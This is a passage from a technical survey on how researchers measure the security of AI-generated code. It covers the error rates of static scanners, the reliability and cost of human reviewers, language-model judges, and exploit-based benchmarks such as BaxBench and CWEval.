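The detector had an advantage because it was also used to choose the tasks. Each task came from a place in open-source code that the detector had flagged. A model received either the ten preceding lines to continue or an instruction that another model had written from the surrounding code. The prompts therefore invited mistakes for which the detector already had a rule. The detector also only had to find insecure coding practices, not specific vulnerabilities, which made its task easier. In C, for example, `strcpy` copies text without checking whether it fits. A call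 to `strcpy` can count as an insecure practice even if the text is always short enough, so a rule that looks for risky calls will seldom be wrong.

The detector's known error rates can be used to correct its estimate of how often models write insecure code. In tests by Bhatt and colleagues, the detector flagged an average of 30% of completions as insecure. Its precision was 96%, so about 28.8% of all completions were flagged correctly. It caught 79% of the insecure completions, so the corrected rate is 28.8 / 0.79, or about 36%. This works because the team measured the error rates on completions from the same test cases.

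### How the choice of sample can raise recall

CodeQL can be very accurate when researchers match its queries to the tasks. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used CodeQL queries for specific CWEs. The original benchmark's creators had inspected these queries by hand and found one false positive and one false negative, both of which the CodeQL team fixed. The paper's researchers then inspected 40 generated outputs, half of them flagged. CodeQL was right about 37, with a precision of 95.0% and a recall of 90.5%.

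CodeQL correctly flagged 19 vulnerable programs and missed 2, but that recall of 19 out of 21 holds only for this sample. Half of the sampled programs had a flag, a much larger share than in an ordinary set of outputs. Suppose CodeQL flags 100 of 1,000 programs, with the same error rates among flagged and unflagged programs as in the sample. It would be right about 95 of the flagged programs and miss vulnerabilities in 10% of the other 900, or 90. Its recall would be 95 out of 185, about 51%.

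The 10% is also uncertain, because it rests on 2 misses among 20 unflagged programs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. This uncertainty doesn't affect precision, which depends only on the flagged programs. Precision is often easier to measure well than recall, because a reviewer needs to read only what the scanner reports, while estimating recall requires reading many programs in which the scanner found nothing.

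### How far scanners disagree with one another

Researchers without reference labels can still compare scanners with each other. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) had ten models write C and C++ programs for 84 prompts, once with an ordinary instruction and once with an instruction to write secure code. They scanned the programs with CodeQL, Snyk Code (a commercial tool) and CodeShield (which Meta designed for model-written code).

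The scanners reported mostly different types of weakness. By the researchers' count, CodeQL alone reported 33 CWEs, Snyk Code alone reported 10 and CodeShield alone reported 1. CodeQL shared 3 others with Snyk Code and 2 with CodeShield, and no CWE was reported by all three. Snyk Code reported nothing in the programs written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, while CodeQL flagged 34% of the files Gemini wrote under the ordinary instruction.

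The scanners disagree less than these counts suggest. Both CodeQL and Snyk Code reported relative path traversal, but it is labeled "CWE-023" in one set of results and "CWE-23" in the other. Counting it as shared raises the overlap from 5 of 49 CWEs to 6 of 48. The scanners also use different numbers for closely related mistakes. For memory overflows, CodeQL mostly reported CWE-120, CWE-787 and CWE-805, Snyk Code reported CWE-122, and CodeShield reported CWE-119. CodeQL's counts for its three CWEs rise and fall together from model to model, which suggests that a single alert often carries all three. Some of the CWEs that only one scanner reported are probably the same overflows labeled with different numbers.

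The remaining differences come from the scanners' rules and the files they could analyse. Snyk Code has 31 rules for C and C++ and CodeShield has 23, while CodeQL ran with an extended set of queries. CodeQL could analyse only the files that compiled, and several didn't. Nobody labelled the programs as vulnerable or secure, so the comparison can't show which scanner was right where they differed.

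Results differ on other code. *PurpCode* (2025) compared CodeQL with CodeGuru, Amazon's scanner, on the same generated programs. CodeGuru reported 11 of 25 critical CWEs and CodeQL only 4, and a manual check found false positives among CodeQL's most common reports. The number of CWEs a tool reports is a poor measure of its accuracy, though, because false alarms can raise the count.

In Lunghi and colleagues' results, agreement between two scanners depended heavily on the task. On RiskyPy, Semgrep and Bandit each flagged 90.0% of DeepSeek's programs. On BaxBench, Semgrep flagged 34.1% and Bandit 0.8%. The two scanners share rules for the patterns that dominate RiskyPy, such as `eval` and unsafe XML parsing, so their agreement there doesn't independently confirm the findings.

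### Combining several scanners

Shahid and colleagues take the low overlap as a reason to use several scanners, which requires a rule for combining their results. A union rule flags a program if any scanner flags it, while an intersection rule flags it only if all of them do. Adding a scanner can't lower recall under a union rule or raise it under an intersection rule.

Combining scanners usually moves precision and recall in opposite directions, but not always. If two scanners flag entirely different programs, the precision of their combined flags lies between their separate precisions, so the second scanner adds recall with little loss of precision. Requiring both scanners to flag a program improves precision only if they agree more often when they are right than when they are wrong, since scanners with the same faulty rule will make the same mistake.

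Firouzi and Ghafari report that counting only the programs flagged by both Semgrep and CodeQL gave a recall of 0.30 and a precision of 0.76. This implies that both scanners correctly flagged about 126 programs and wrongly flagged about 40. Counting programs flagged by either scanner would therefore give about 143 + 227 − 126 = 244 true positives and 71 + 210 − 40 = 241 false positives.

| Rule | Correct flags | False positives | Recall | Precision | Vulnerable share of unflagged programs |
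|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL alone | 143 | 71 | 34% | 67% | 32% |
| Semgrep alone | 227 | 210 | 54% | 52% | 30% |
| Both flag it | 126 | 40 | 30% | 76% | 32% |
| Either flags it | 244 | 241 | 58% | 50% | 30% |

Adding CodeQL to Semgrep caught only 17 more vulnerable programs and produced 31 more false positives. The two scanners had 126 correct flags in common, compared with about 77 expected if they had found flaws independently. A likely explanation, from Hermann and colleagues' survey, is that static analysers repeatedly target the same well-known problems, such as SQL injection and buffer overflows. Scanners that differ widely in the CWEs they report can still find mostly the same vulnerable programs.

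The programs that both scanners flagged are more useful for deciding what to review first, since about three quarters of them were vulnerable. Accepting the remaining programs without review would be a mistake, because 32% of those were vulnerable too.

Combining the findings of several methods can also make a study mislabel programs. According to Firouzi and Ghafari, Gong and colleagues counted a program as vulnerable if manual review, CodeQL or Bandit flagged it. Under that rule, a program that either scanner wrongly flags counts as vulnerable, even if the human reviewer disagreed.

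### Why the figures vary so much

The estimates are easier to compare side by side:

| Source | Scanner | Reference label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siddiq and Santos | CodeQL | Target CWE, by hand | Not measured | At most 25% |
| Bhatt and colleagues | Their own detector | Insecure practice, by hand | 96% | 79% |
| *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* | CodeQL | Manual inspection | 95% | 90.5%, in a balanced sample |
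| Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL | Target CWE, by hand | 67% | 34% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Semgrep | Target CWE, by hand | 52% | 54% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, SecEvalPlus | Semgrep or Bandit | Security tests | 75–83% | 4–6% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, BaxBench | Semgrep or Bandit | Exploits | 39–70% | 32–88% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, RiskyPy | Semgrep or Bandit | Model judge | 48–61% | 80–94% |

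Task selection probably has the largest effect on recall. Lunghi and colleagues used the same scanners, settings and models on two benchmarks, yet recall was about 5% on SecEvalPlus and at least 80% on RiskyPy. The benchmarks also have different oracles, but the scanners' flagging rates suggest that the tasks explain the gap. The scanners flagged at most 6% of the working programs on SecEvalPlus and at least 75% on RiskyPy. Recall is high on both of the benchmarks whose creators used scanners to choose the tasks, RiskyPy and CyberSecEval.

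A scanner can find only the flaws its rules cover. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) targeted the 25 most dangerous CWEs, but CodeQL covered only some of them, so a clean result doesn't show that the others are absent. More rules help only if they fit the code. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), CodeQL missed an operating system command injection (CWE-78) in a program from a small Qwen model, both with its default rules and with GitHub's extended ones.

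The effect of programming language on scanners' error rates is harder to assess, because most of the measurements come from Python code. Firouzi and Ghafari tested only Python, as did Lunghi and colleagues. The error rates they measured may not hold for C, where memory errors are common, scanners use different rules, and CodeQL skips programs that don't compile.

Whether a scanner's verdict counts as an error depends on the study's oracle, the standard used to decide what is vulnerable. For example, a scanner might flag a call to `strcpy` in a program where the copied text always fits. That flag is correct if the study counts insecure practices, but a false positive if it counts successful exploits. If the study looks only for SQL injection, the same flag may be a false positive or may not count at all.

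No standard benchmark would settle these choices. Hermann and colleagues found that the creators of nearly all 246 analysers in their survey had evaluated them on custom benchmarks, and that more than half of the papers didn't systematically report limitations. Only 11.8% of the analysers were claimed to have detected even one exploitable vulnerability. A team that wants to know how often a scanner is wrong about the team's generated code therefore has to label a sample of that code, including programs the scanner didn't flag.

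## How reliable and costly is manual review, and can a language model replace it?

When researchers score a scanner against human labels, they count any flaw that the scanner caught and the reviewer missed as a false positive. Reviewers do miss flaws, they often disagree with one another, and their time is expensive.

### A sound review protocol

The main safeguards are simple:

1. The team writes down what counts as vulnerable before anyone reads a program: which CWEs count, whether a flaw must be exploitable, and what reviewers may assume about where the program will run.
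2. Two people label each program independently, without seeing a scanner's report or each other's verdicts.
3. A third person settles any disagreements that remain after discussion.
4. The team publishes how often the two reviewers agreed before they discussed anything.

Hiding the scanner's report from the reviewer matters because a flag draws attention to one line and away from the rest. The reviewer then tends to agree with the scanner, which makes the scanner look more accurate than it is. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security labelled 50 findings without seeing the verdicts of the model they were checking.

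Some teams review only code that a scanner has flagged. According to Firouzi and Ghafari, Fu and colleagues had two reviewers inspect code already filtered as insecure, and Tony and colleagues reviewed the warnings from Bandit and CodeQL and discarded the false positives. This kind of review can measure a scanner's precision but not its recall.

In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, a doctoral student and a master's student labelled the programs, and a faculty expert settled the disputes they couldn't resolve. Only 108 of the 1,080 programs had a second reader. The reviewers also examined GPT-4o's critiques of its own code, which may have swayed their labels if they read the critiques first.

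### What a reader can judge and a scanner can't

Lunghi and colleagues list business logic flaws and missing authorization checks among the things that pattern-based rules can't detect. This invented Flask function has both:

```python
@app.route("/refund", methods=["POST"])
@login_required
def refund():
    order = Order.query.get_or_404(request.form["order_id"])
    order.customer.balance += order.total
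    db.session.commit()
    return "Refunded"
```

The function looks up an order and credits its price to the customer. It passes the order number to the database safely and requires a login. But it never records that it has refunded the order, so a customer who sends the same request three times receives the money three times. It also lets any customer approve a refund, which most shops leave to staff.

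A reviewer can notice both problems by asking what a refund is for. The first is wrong in any shop. Some shops let customers cancel their own orders, so the second is wrong only if this shop has a rule against it, and that rule appears nowhere in the code. If the task description doesn't include the rule either, two competent reviewers can reach opposite verdicts on the same program.

### Cohen's kappa, worked through

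Two reviewers who labelled programs at random would still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when the reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce.

Lunghi and colleagues had two software engineering experts, with eight and seven years of experience, label the same 50 programs from the RiskyPy benchmark. A program was secure if it contained no vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in the context of the task. The published totals give this table:

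| | Second engineer: secure | Second engineer: vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer: secure | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| First engineer: vulnerable | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 17 | 33 | 50 |

They agreed on 15 + 18 = 33 programs, so the observed agreement is 0.66. The first engineer called 60% of the programs secure and the second 34%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "secure" on 0.60 × 0.34 = 0.204 of the programs and both would say "vulnerable" on 0.40 × 0.66 = 0.264. Chance agreement is therefore 0.468, and

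kappa = (0.66 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468) = 0.361

This is "fair" agreement on the scale that Lunghi and colleagues use. The figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 50 programs, and the usual approximation gives a range of about 0.11 to 0.61.

Most of the disagreement was about strictness. In 15 of the 17 disputed cases, the second engineer called a program vulnerable that the first had accepted. The first accepted 30 programs and the second 17, so they could have agreed on at most 37, which would have given a kappa of 0.51. They agreed on 33, so they probably had similar views about which programs were worse but used different thresholds for calling a program vulnerable.

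A published vulnerability rate depends heavily on what the reviewer counts as vulnerable. The first engineer labeled 40% of these programs vulnerable, and the second labeled 66%.

### Why narrow questions produce more agreement

Firouzi and Ghafari report a kappa of 0.94, which corresponds to about three disagreements in 108 programs, given that 39% were vulnerable. Their reviewers only had to decide whether a program contained the one CWE its task targeted. The RiskyPy engineers had many more chances to disagree because they had to consider every possible flaw and then decide whether an attacker could exploit it.

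Small disagreements between reviewers add up when a review covers many questions. If two reviewers answer nine yes-or-no questions about a program and agree on each one 96% of the time, they agree on all nine only 69% of the time, assuming their disagreements are independent. *DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop among people who checked tasks for a new benchmark against nine criteria. On a measure similar to kappa, their agreement was 0.963 on the individual criteria but 0.684 on whether a task met all nine.

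The kappa of 0.94 may also overstate how much the reviewers agreed independently. Firouzi and Ghafari describe how the reviewers resolved their disagreements and then report the agreement achieved "in the end". If they calculated kappa after the discussion, it partly measures how well the reviewers could persuade each other.

Reviewers who check code for one specific weakness agree often, but they may miss other vulnerabilities because they aren't looking for them. That is acceptable in a study that tests one CWE per task. A developer deciding whether to accept a program needs to know whether it has any vulnerabilities, and experts agree least on that question.

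### What reviewers miss

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, because two people can overlook the same flaw. Researchers test for this by giving reviewers code with planted or already known flaws. Most of these experiments used code written by people.

In a study published in 2013, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. None found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

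Later experiments examined why reviewers miss vulnerabilities. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), participants reviewed a code change that contained an ordinary bug and either an SQL injection or a missing check on a quantity. The researchers then told them that the change had a vulnerability and let them look again. Many who had missed it now found it, so they could recognise the flaw but hadn't been looking for it. Another 60 people still couldn't find it.

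Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested the effect of instructions directly. They asked 150 participants, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a website. The code had two planted flaws. When a database error occurred, it wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break quickly. The researchers varied what they told the reviewers:

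| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

A one-sentence instruction about security raised the combined detection rate for the two flaws from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times. Braz and colleagues describe the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even though each checklist covered both flaws.

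Many reviewers who missed MD5 said they lacked the knowledge to recognise it. The only person who found the logged password without a prompt worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this mistake. A scanner can find the name MD5 with a simple rule, so manual review isn't always more sensitive.

Even among reviewers who were looking for security problems, about half missed the logged password. If two such reviewers worked independently, at least one would find it 71% of the time, and with four, at least one would find it 91% of the time. Real teams will do worse because colleagues often have the same gaps in their knowledge. Counting every flaw that anyone reports would also include everyone's false positives.

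Most reviewers aren't told to look for security problems. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers and asked what they focus on when reviewing code. Only 9 mentioned security, but once the survey brought it up, 111 said they always consider it.

There is less evidence about generated code. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (*From Preventive to Reactive*, 2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched them do security-relevant tasks with Google's Gemini. None of those they observed asked for secure code in their first prompt, even though some had just described the relevant vulnerability in the interview. They left security to the review stage, where they were also under time pressure, and they trusted security-critical code about as much as routine code. Bappy and colleagues also describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which developers received doctored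 ChatGPT answers and often accepted insecure suggestions, such as MD5.

The RiskyPy labels give a rough lower bound on manual review's error rate on generated code. If every program has one right answer, one of the two engineers was wrong about each of the 17 disputed programs. That makes at least 17 errors in 100 verdicts, and more if both engineers were wrong about any other program. Both knew they were judging security and had no release deadline.

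### Reviewers under pressure

Language models increase the amount of code to review much faster than companies add reviewers. According to GitHub figures cited in *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), monthly commits (saved sets of changes) rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of them. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

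| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, and most of the extra work went into approvals without a comment. Some of these approvals may follow a careful reading, but reviewers who aren't thinking about security rarely notice security flaws even when they do comment.

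He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that the company later reversed, and no sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after a merge. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The findings are weak evidence about security, because a vulnerability can go unexploited in working code for years. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so the shift may be smaller elsewhere.

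### What expert time costs

Neither Firouzi and Ghafari nor Lunghi and colleagues say how long the labelling they describe took, so any cost estimate requires assumptions. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes for a short program, a third person needs ten minutes to settle a dispute, and everyone costs $100 an hour.

Patir and colleagues had ten models write one program for each of 307 tasks in three languages, which makes 9,210 programs. Labelling all of them by hand would cost:

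| Work | Programs | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent readings | 9,210 | 1,535 | $153,500 |
| Settling disputes, if reviewers disagree on 34% | 3,131 | 522 | $52,200 |
| Settling disputes, if reviewers disagree on 3% | 276 | 46 | $4,600 |

The 34% is how often the RiskyPy engineers disagreed on a broad question, and the 3% is roughly Firouzi and Ghafari's disagreement rate on a single CWE. At these rates, manual review would cost about $206,000 in total for a broad question and about $158,000 for a narrow one. The gap is probably larger in practice, since looking for every possible flaw takes longer than looking for one. If a program takes ten minutes to read instead of five, the cost of the readings doubles.

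Manual review is impractical for larger studies. Reading each of the 380,800 programs that Santos de Moura and colleagues assessed twice would take about 63,500 hours, or 35 years of one person's working time. Exploit tests also need expert time, but a team writes them only once per task and can then run them on any number of programs.

Teams can save money by doing fewer readings. In Firouzi and Ghafari's scheme, one reviewer reads every program and a second reads every tenth. This takes 1,188 readings instead of the 2,160 needed to read every program twice, but it leaves most of the first reviewer's mistakes in place. Random sampling saves more, because a team needs only about 385 programs to estimate one model's rate of vulnerable programs to within five percentage points. Reading each program in the sample twice takes 64 hours and costs $6,400, however many programs the model generated.

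### Model judges as a cheaper reviewer

A model judge is a language model used to decide whether code is secure. It can review thousands of programs in the time a person needs for a few, so many studies now use one instead of human reviewers.

Lunghi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the judge for RiskyPy. Its verdicts matched the first engineer's on 74% of the 50 programs and the second's on 72%, while the two engineers agreed with each other on only 66%. Judging by these rates, the model seems like a good substitute for either engineer.

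Agreeing with two engineers more often than they agree with each other is easier than it looks, because when they disagree about a program, any verdict matches one of them. On the 17 disputed programs, the judge matched one engineer nine times and the other eight times, about what random guessing would produce. Only the 33 undisputed programs can show how good the judge is, and it matched the engineers on 28 of them (85%). Had it matched them on just 25, it would still have agreed with the engineers more often, on average, than they did with each other. With so few programs, its true rate of agreement on undisputed cases could be anywhere from about 69% to 93%.

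Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, trained a small Llama model for this work. They used labelled programs, including 216 that were written by models and annotated by three master's students. The resulting judge, VC-Judge, decides only whether a program contains the type of vulnerability that the program's task was designed to provoke. They compared several judges with human experts on three sets of programs: answers to the original 2021 Copilot tasks, answers to harder variants, and attempted repairs of vulnerable code.

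| | Original tasks | Harder variants | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC-Judge | 78.2% | 74.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.4% | 72.5% | 71.7% |
| The same small Llama model, untrained | 57.4% | 68.3% | 57.9% |
| CodeQL | 63.4% | 71.3% | 55.8% |

VC-Judge agreed with the experts most often on all three sets, although it led CodeQL by only three points on the harder variants. Its training programs came from the same benchmark, and the percentages for the original tasks fit a test sample of 216 programs. If those 216 were the programs that the students annotated for training, the first column overstates how well the judge would do on new code.

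CodeQL's main problem, which the table understates, is that its errors nearly all go in one direction. It put the share of secure programs 34 to 37 percentage points above the experts' figure, while VC-Judge was never more than about six points off. If the CodeQL figures all cover the same programs, one of them must be wrong. On the harder variants, CodeQL's classifications reportedly differed from the experts' for about 28.8% of the programs, but its overall share of secure programs differed by 37.3 points. The difference in overall shares can't be larger than the share of programs classified differently.

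GPT-4 Turbo's errors, by contrast, balanced out, as Semgrep's did on Firouzi and Ghafari's programs. On the harder variants, it judged the same share of programs secure as the experts did, but it disagreed with them about more than a quarter of the individual programs.

A model can also score well because most of the programs in the test are vulnerable. Mou and colleagues had 20 models look for vulnerabilities in 531 programs and concluded from their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, that most performed well. But the published recall figures imply that 477 of the 531 programs were vulnerable. A model that called every program vulnerable would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 89.8% and an F1 of 94.64%. Two of the 20 models had exactly that F1 and 100% recall. None had a higher F1, and GPT-4o's was slightly lower.

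### The question matters for models too

Patir and colleagues gave their judge, the small model GPT-5 nano, a much easier job. They ran each program on an attack input and recorded which parts of the code ran. They gave the judge the code, the attack, this record and the outcome that a secure program should produce, and it only had to decide whether the attack had succeeded. This information can show whether an attack succeeded when the output alone does not. In their example, a secure program rejects a forbidden file path, while a vulnerable one tries to open the file and fails, but both return the same empty answer.

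The judge in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* had one of the easiest tasks, deciding whether a finding matched a vulnerability the researchers already knew about. One of the hardest was in *CR-Bench-v2*, where Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort review comments into those that identified a known bug, those that were useful in some other way, and noise. Three experts sorted the same comments, and pairs of experts agreed at rates between 0.48 and 0.75.

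| Source | What the judge decides | Result against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* | Does this finding match a known vulnerability? | Agrees on 48 of 50 (96%) |
| Patir and colleagues | Did this attack succeed? | F1 of 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the prompt |
| Mou and colleagues | Does this program contain this type of flaw? | Agrees on 74% to 78% |
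| Lunghi and colleagues | Does this program contain any exploitable flaw? | Agrees on 72% and 74% |
| Pereira and colleagues | Bug found, useful comment or noise? | Agrees with the majority on 43 of 60 (72%) |

The studies used different models and different code, so the table can't prove that the results differ because the judges were asked different questions. But the order is what the human results would suggest, and the judge with the narrowest question did far better than the others.

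Finding flaws without any hint is harder still. Pereira and colleagues also had models review 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects, each containing a known defect. The code was written by humans, and few of the defects concerned security. The best systems found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although the judges rated 78% of its comments as useful, so a developer could easily overrate it. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) ran a similar test on open-source code with labelled vulnerabilities. Copilot's review feature often missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and mostly commented on minor matters such as style and typing errors. Both studies tested particular products at one time, and newer models may do much better.

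A model can also reject a vulnerable program for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* separately scores whether a reviewer reached the right verdict and whether it identified the actual vulnerability. If the model names the wrong flaw, the developer may fix something harmless and leave the vulnerability in place.

### Prompts and thresholds

The wording of a prompt can make a model judge stricter or more lenient, much as the two RiskyPy engineers differed in strictness. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if code met its requirements, not whether it was secure. The models often rejected correct code. Changing the prompt, for example by asking for an explanation or a proposed fix, reduced either false rejections or false acceptances but increased the other.

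The choice of prompt matters less when the question is narrow. Patir and colleagues tried four versions of their prompt on 153 security cases, and the F1 score stayed between 0.84 and 0.88. Their judge was much less reliable on some types of flaw than on others, with an F1 of about 0.92 on input validation but only 0.67 to 0.75 on code injection and SQL injection, which had five or six cases each.

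The threshold for rating a review comment useful also depends on which model is the judge. Pereira and colleagues had three models score the same comments from nine systems. GPT-5.4 gave every system its highest usefulness rating, and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave every system its lowest. Percentages from different judges therefore can't be compared, even when both judges are reasonable. The three models did mostly agree about which of two systems was better.

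### Blind spots in common with the author

A model that doesn't know about a weakness may write it into a program and then fail to notice it as a judge. Mou and colleagues asked each of their 20 models to find vulnerabilities in code that it had written itself. For 16 of them, recall was lower than on the benchmark's programs, which an older OpenAI model had written:

| Model | Recall on the benchmark's programs | Recall on its own programs |
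|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 63.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 94.5% | 77.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 97.7% | 12.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 88.0% |

Blind spots are only one possible explanation. Each model's own programs differed from the benchmark's, and their flaws may have been harder to find. Mistral 7B showed the opposite pattern, so models aren't always worse at reviewing their own code. All of these models are now old.

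Using a judge from a different developer is a sensible precaution and easy to test. In Patir and colleagues' benchmark, an OpenAI model judged the programs and another OpenAI model ranked first. When the team tried Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, it matched the human labels about as well, with an F1 of 0.891 against the OpenAI judge's 0.895. Claude was stricter, and most of its mistakes were rejections of secure code. The similar scores make gross favouritism by the OpenAI judge less likely. To rule it out, the team would need to compare that judge's errors on programs written by OpenAI models with its errors on programs written by other models.

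### Why agreement with people isn't accuracy

All of these judges are scored against human labels, which contain errors. If an expert labels 90% of programs correctly, a perfect judge would agree with the expert only 90% of the time, while a less accurate judge that made exactly the same mistakes as the expert would agree 100% of the time.

In the RiskyPy study, the two engineers disagreed about 17 of the 50 programs, so no judge could have agreed with them on more than 83% on average. GPT-5.1 averaged 73%. The ten-point gap could come from the judge's mistakes, from programs on which both engineers were wrong, or from a mix of the two. Collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't show how much each contributed.

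Small validation samples add to the uncertainty. *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code via Metamorphic Testing* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its judge and checked 36 of its verdicts. Even if all 36 had been right, the judge could still be wrong about 8% of the time. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), Claude Code listed up to five vulnerabilities in each of nine scripts, and the researchers recorded its findings without changing them. The design is reasonable for their goal of learning what an inexperienced user would see, but it can't establish how many of the reported vulnerabilities were real.

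Some vulnerability labels don't depend on anyone's judgment. *Broken by Default* (2026) used Z3, an automated solver, to prove that 89 generated programs were vulnerable. When the models that had written these programs were asked to review them, they missed 21.3% of them. A successful attack also proves that a program is vulnerable, without requiring a formal model of it.

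## What do runtime tests prove, and what do they miss?

A successful attack proves that a program is vulnerable, but a failed one proves little. A test can also wrongly report that an attack succeeded. How much a runtime test proves therefore depends on which attacks it includes and what outcome it checks for.

### How an exploit test reaches a verdict

One of the BaxBench tasks is a calculator. The server receives an expression such as `1 + 2*3` and returns the result. The shortest way to write this in Python is to pass the expression to `eval`, which runs text as code, so a visitor can send a program instead of a sum. In outline, the exploit test that Vero and colleagues wrote for this task works as follows:

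```python
for attack in ATTACKS:
    reply = requests.post(url, json={"expression": attack})
    if not reply.ok:
        continue
    if "root" in reply.text:
        return "vulnerable"
if file_exists("/danger.txt"):
    return "vulnerable"
return "no flaw found"
```

Each attack tries to run a command on the server. Some run `whoami`, which prints the name of the current user, and others create a file called `/danger.txt`. The attacks include versions for Python, JavaScript, PHP and Ruby, so one test works on servers in different languages. If the reply contains "root", the name of the user that the server runs as, the server has run the command. The attacks don't contain that word, so a server that only repeats its input passes. Checking for the file detects servers that run the command but don't return its output.

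Exploit tests can have bugs of their own. The original test also checks for the number 4, the length of "root", presumably to cover servers that return only numbers. This check can never succeed, because the output of `whoami` ends in a line break, which makes it five characters long. The bug does little harm, since the file check covers the same servers.

Tests for other weaknesses check for different outcomes. CWEval, a benchmark built by Peng and colleagues, uses time limits to catch denial of service, and checks for invalid memory access and for data altered by an attack. *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write BaxBench-style tests. Its tests for path traversal can put a random string in a forbidden file and check whether the server returns it.

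| Weakness | Outcome that counts as a successful attack | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | The reply contains the planted string | Practically nothing |
| Code or command injection | A new file appears, or the reply names the server's user | Very little |
| Out-of-bounds memory access | A sanitizer reports it | Very little |
| SQL injection | The attack has altered the database | An ordinary bug |
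| Uncontrolled resource consumption | The program exceeds a time or memory limit | A slow machine or a heavy but legitimate workload |
| Improper input validation | The reply has the wrong status code | A different but permitted way of refusing the input |

Tests that rely on slow replies or unexpected status codes are more likely to produce false positives than tests that look for a long random string in the reply. Slow replies and unexpected status codes often have harmless causes, but a long random string can't turn up by accident.

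### Two benchmark designs

CWEval has 119 small tasks that cover 31 CWEs in five languages. For each task, Peng and colleagues wrote a secure solution and at least one insecure one. All of these solutions pass the functional tests, but only the secure one passes all the security tests. This proves that the task can be solved securely and that insecure code can still appear to work. It also shows that the tests can distinguish these solutions, although they may still misjudge programs that resemble none of them. The task descriptions avoid words such as "safe" so that they don't prompt the model to write secure code.

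Eleven of the tasks concern memory errors in C. For out-of-bounds access, the researchers compile the program with a sanitizer and use its report to decide whether the code passes. A C program can read past the end of a buffer and still return the right answer, so checking only the output can miss the error.

BaxBench tests whole web applications. Vero and colleagues combined 28 scenarios, such as a calculator or a forum, with 14 web frameworks, which gives 392 tasks. The exploits reach the application only through its web interface, so the same exploit can be run against all 14 frameworks. On average, the exploits for a scenario target 3.3 CWEs. To write them, experts started from a list of suspected flaws and extended it after studying sample solutions from GPT-4o and people. They also ran the static scanner Snyk Code on the samples, so the exploits aren't entirely independent of static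 analysis.

BaxBench also inspects stored data. The prompt specifies where the model should put its database, and after the attacks the benchmark searches every table for unprotected passwords. Unlike the attacks, this check reads tables that an outsider couldn't see, and the weakness it finds does harm only after somebody has stolen the database.

### Scoring several attempts with func-sec@k

Language models give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers usually collect several programs per task. CWEval's main score, func-sec@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k programs both works and is secure. If a model wrote n programs for a task and c of them passed all the tests, the score for that task is

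func-sec@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs come from the n − c that failed. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs and 3 of them pass. For k = 1, the score is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs, and 21 of those contain only failures, so the score is 1 − 21/252 = 0.92.

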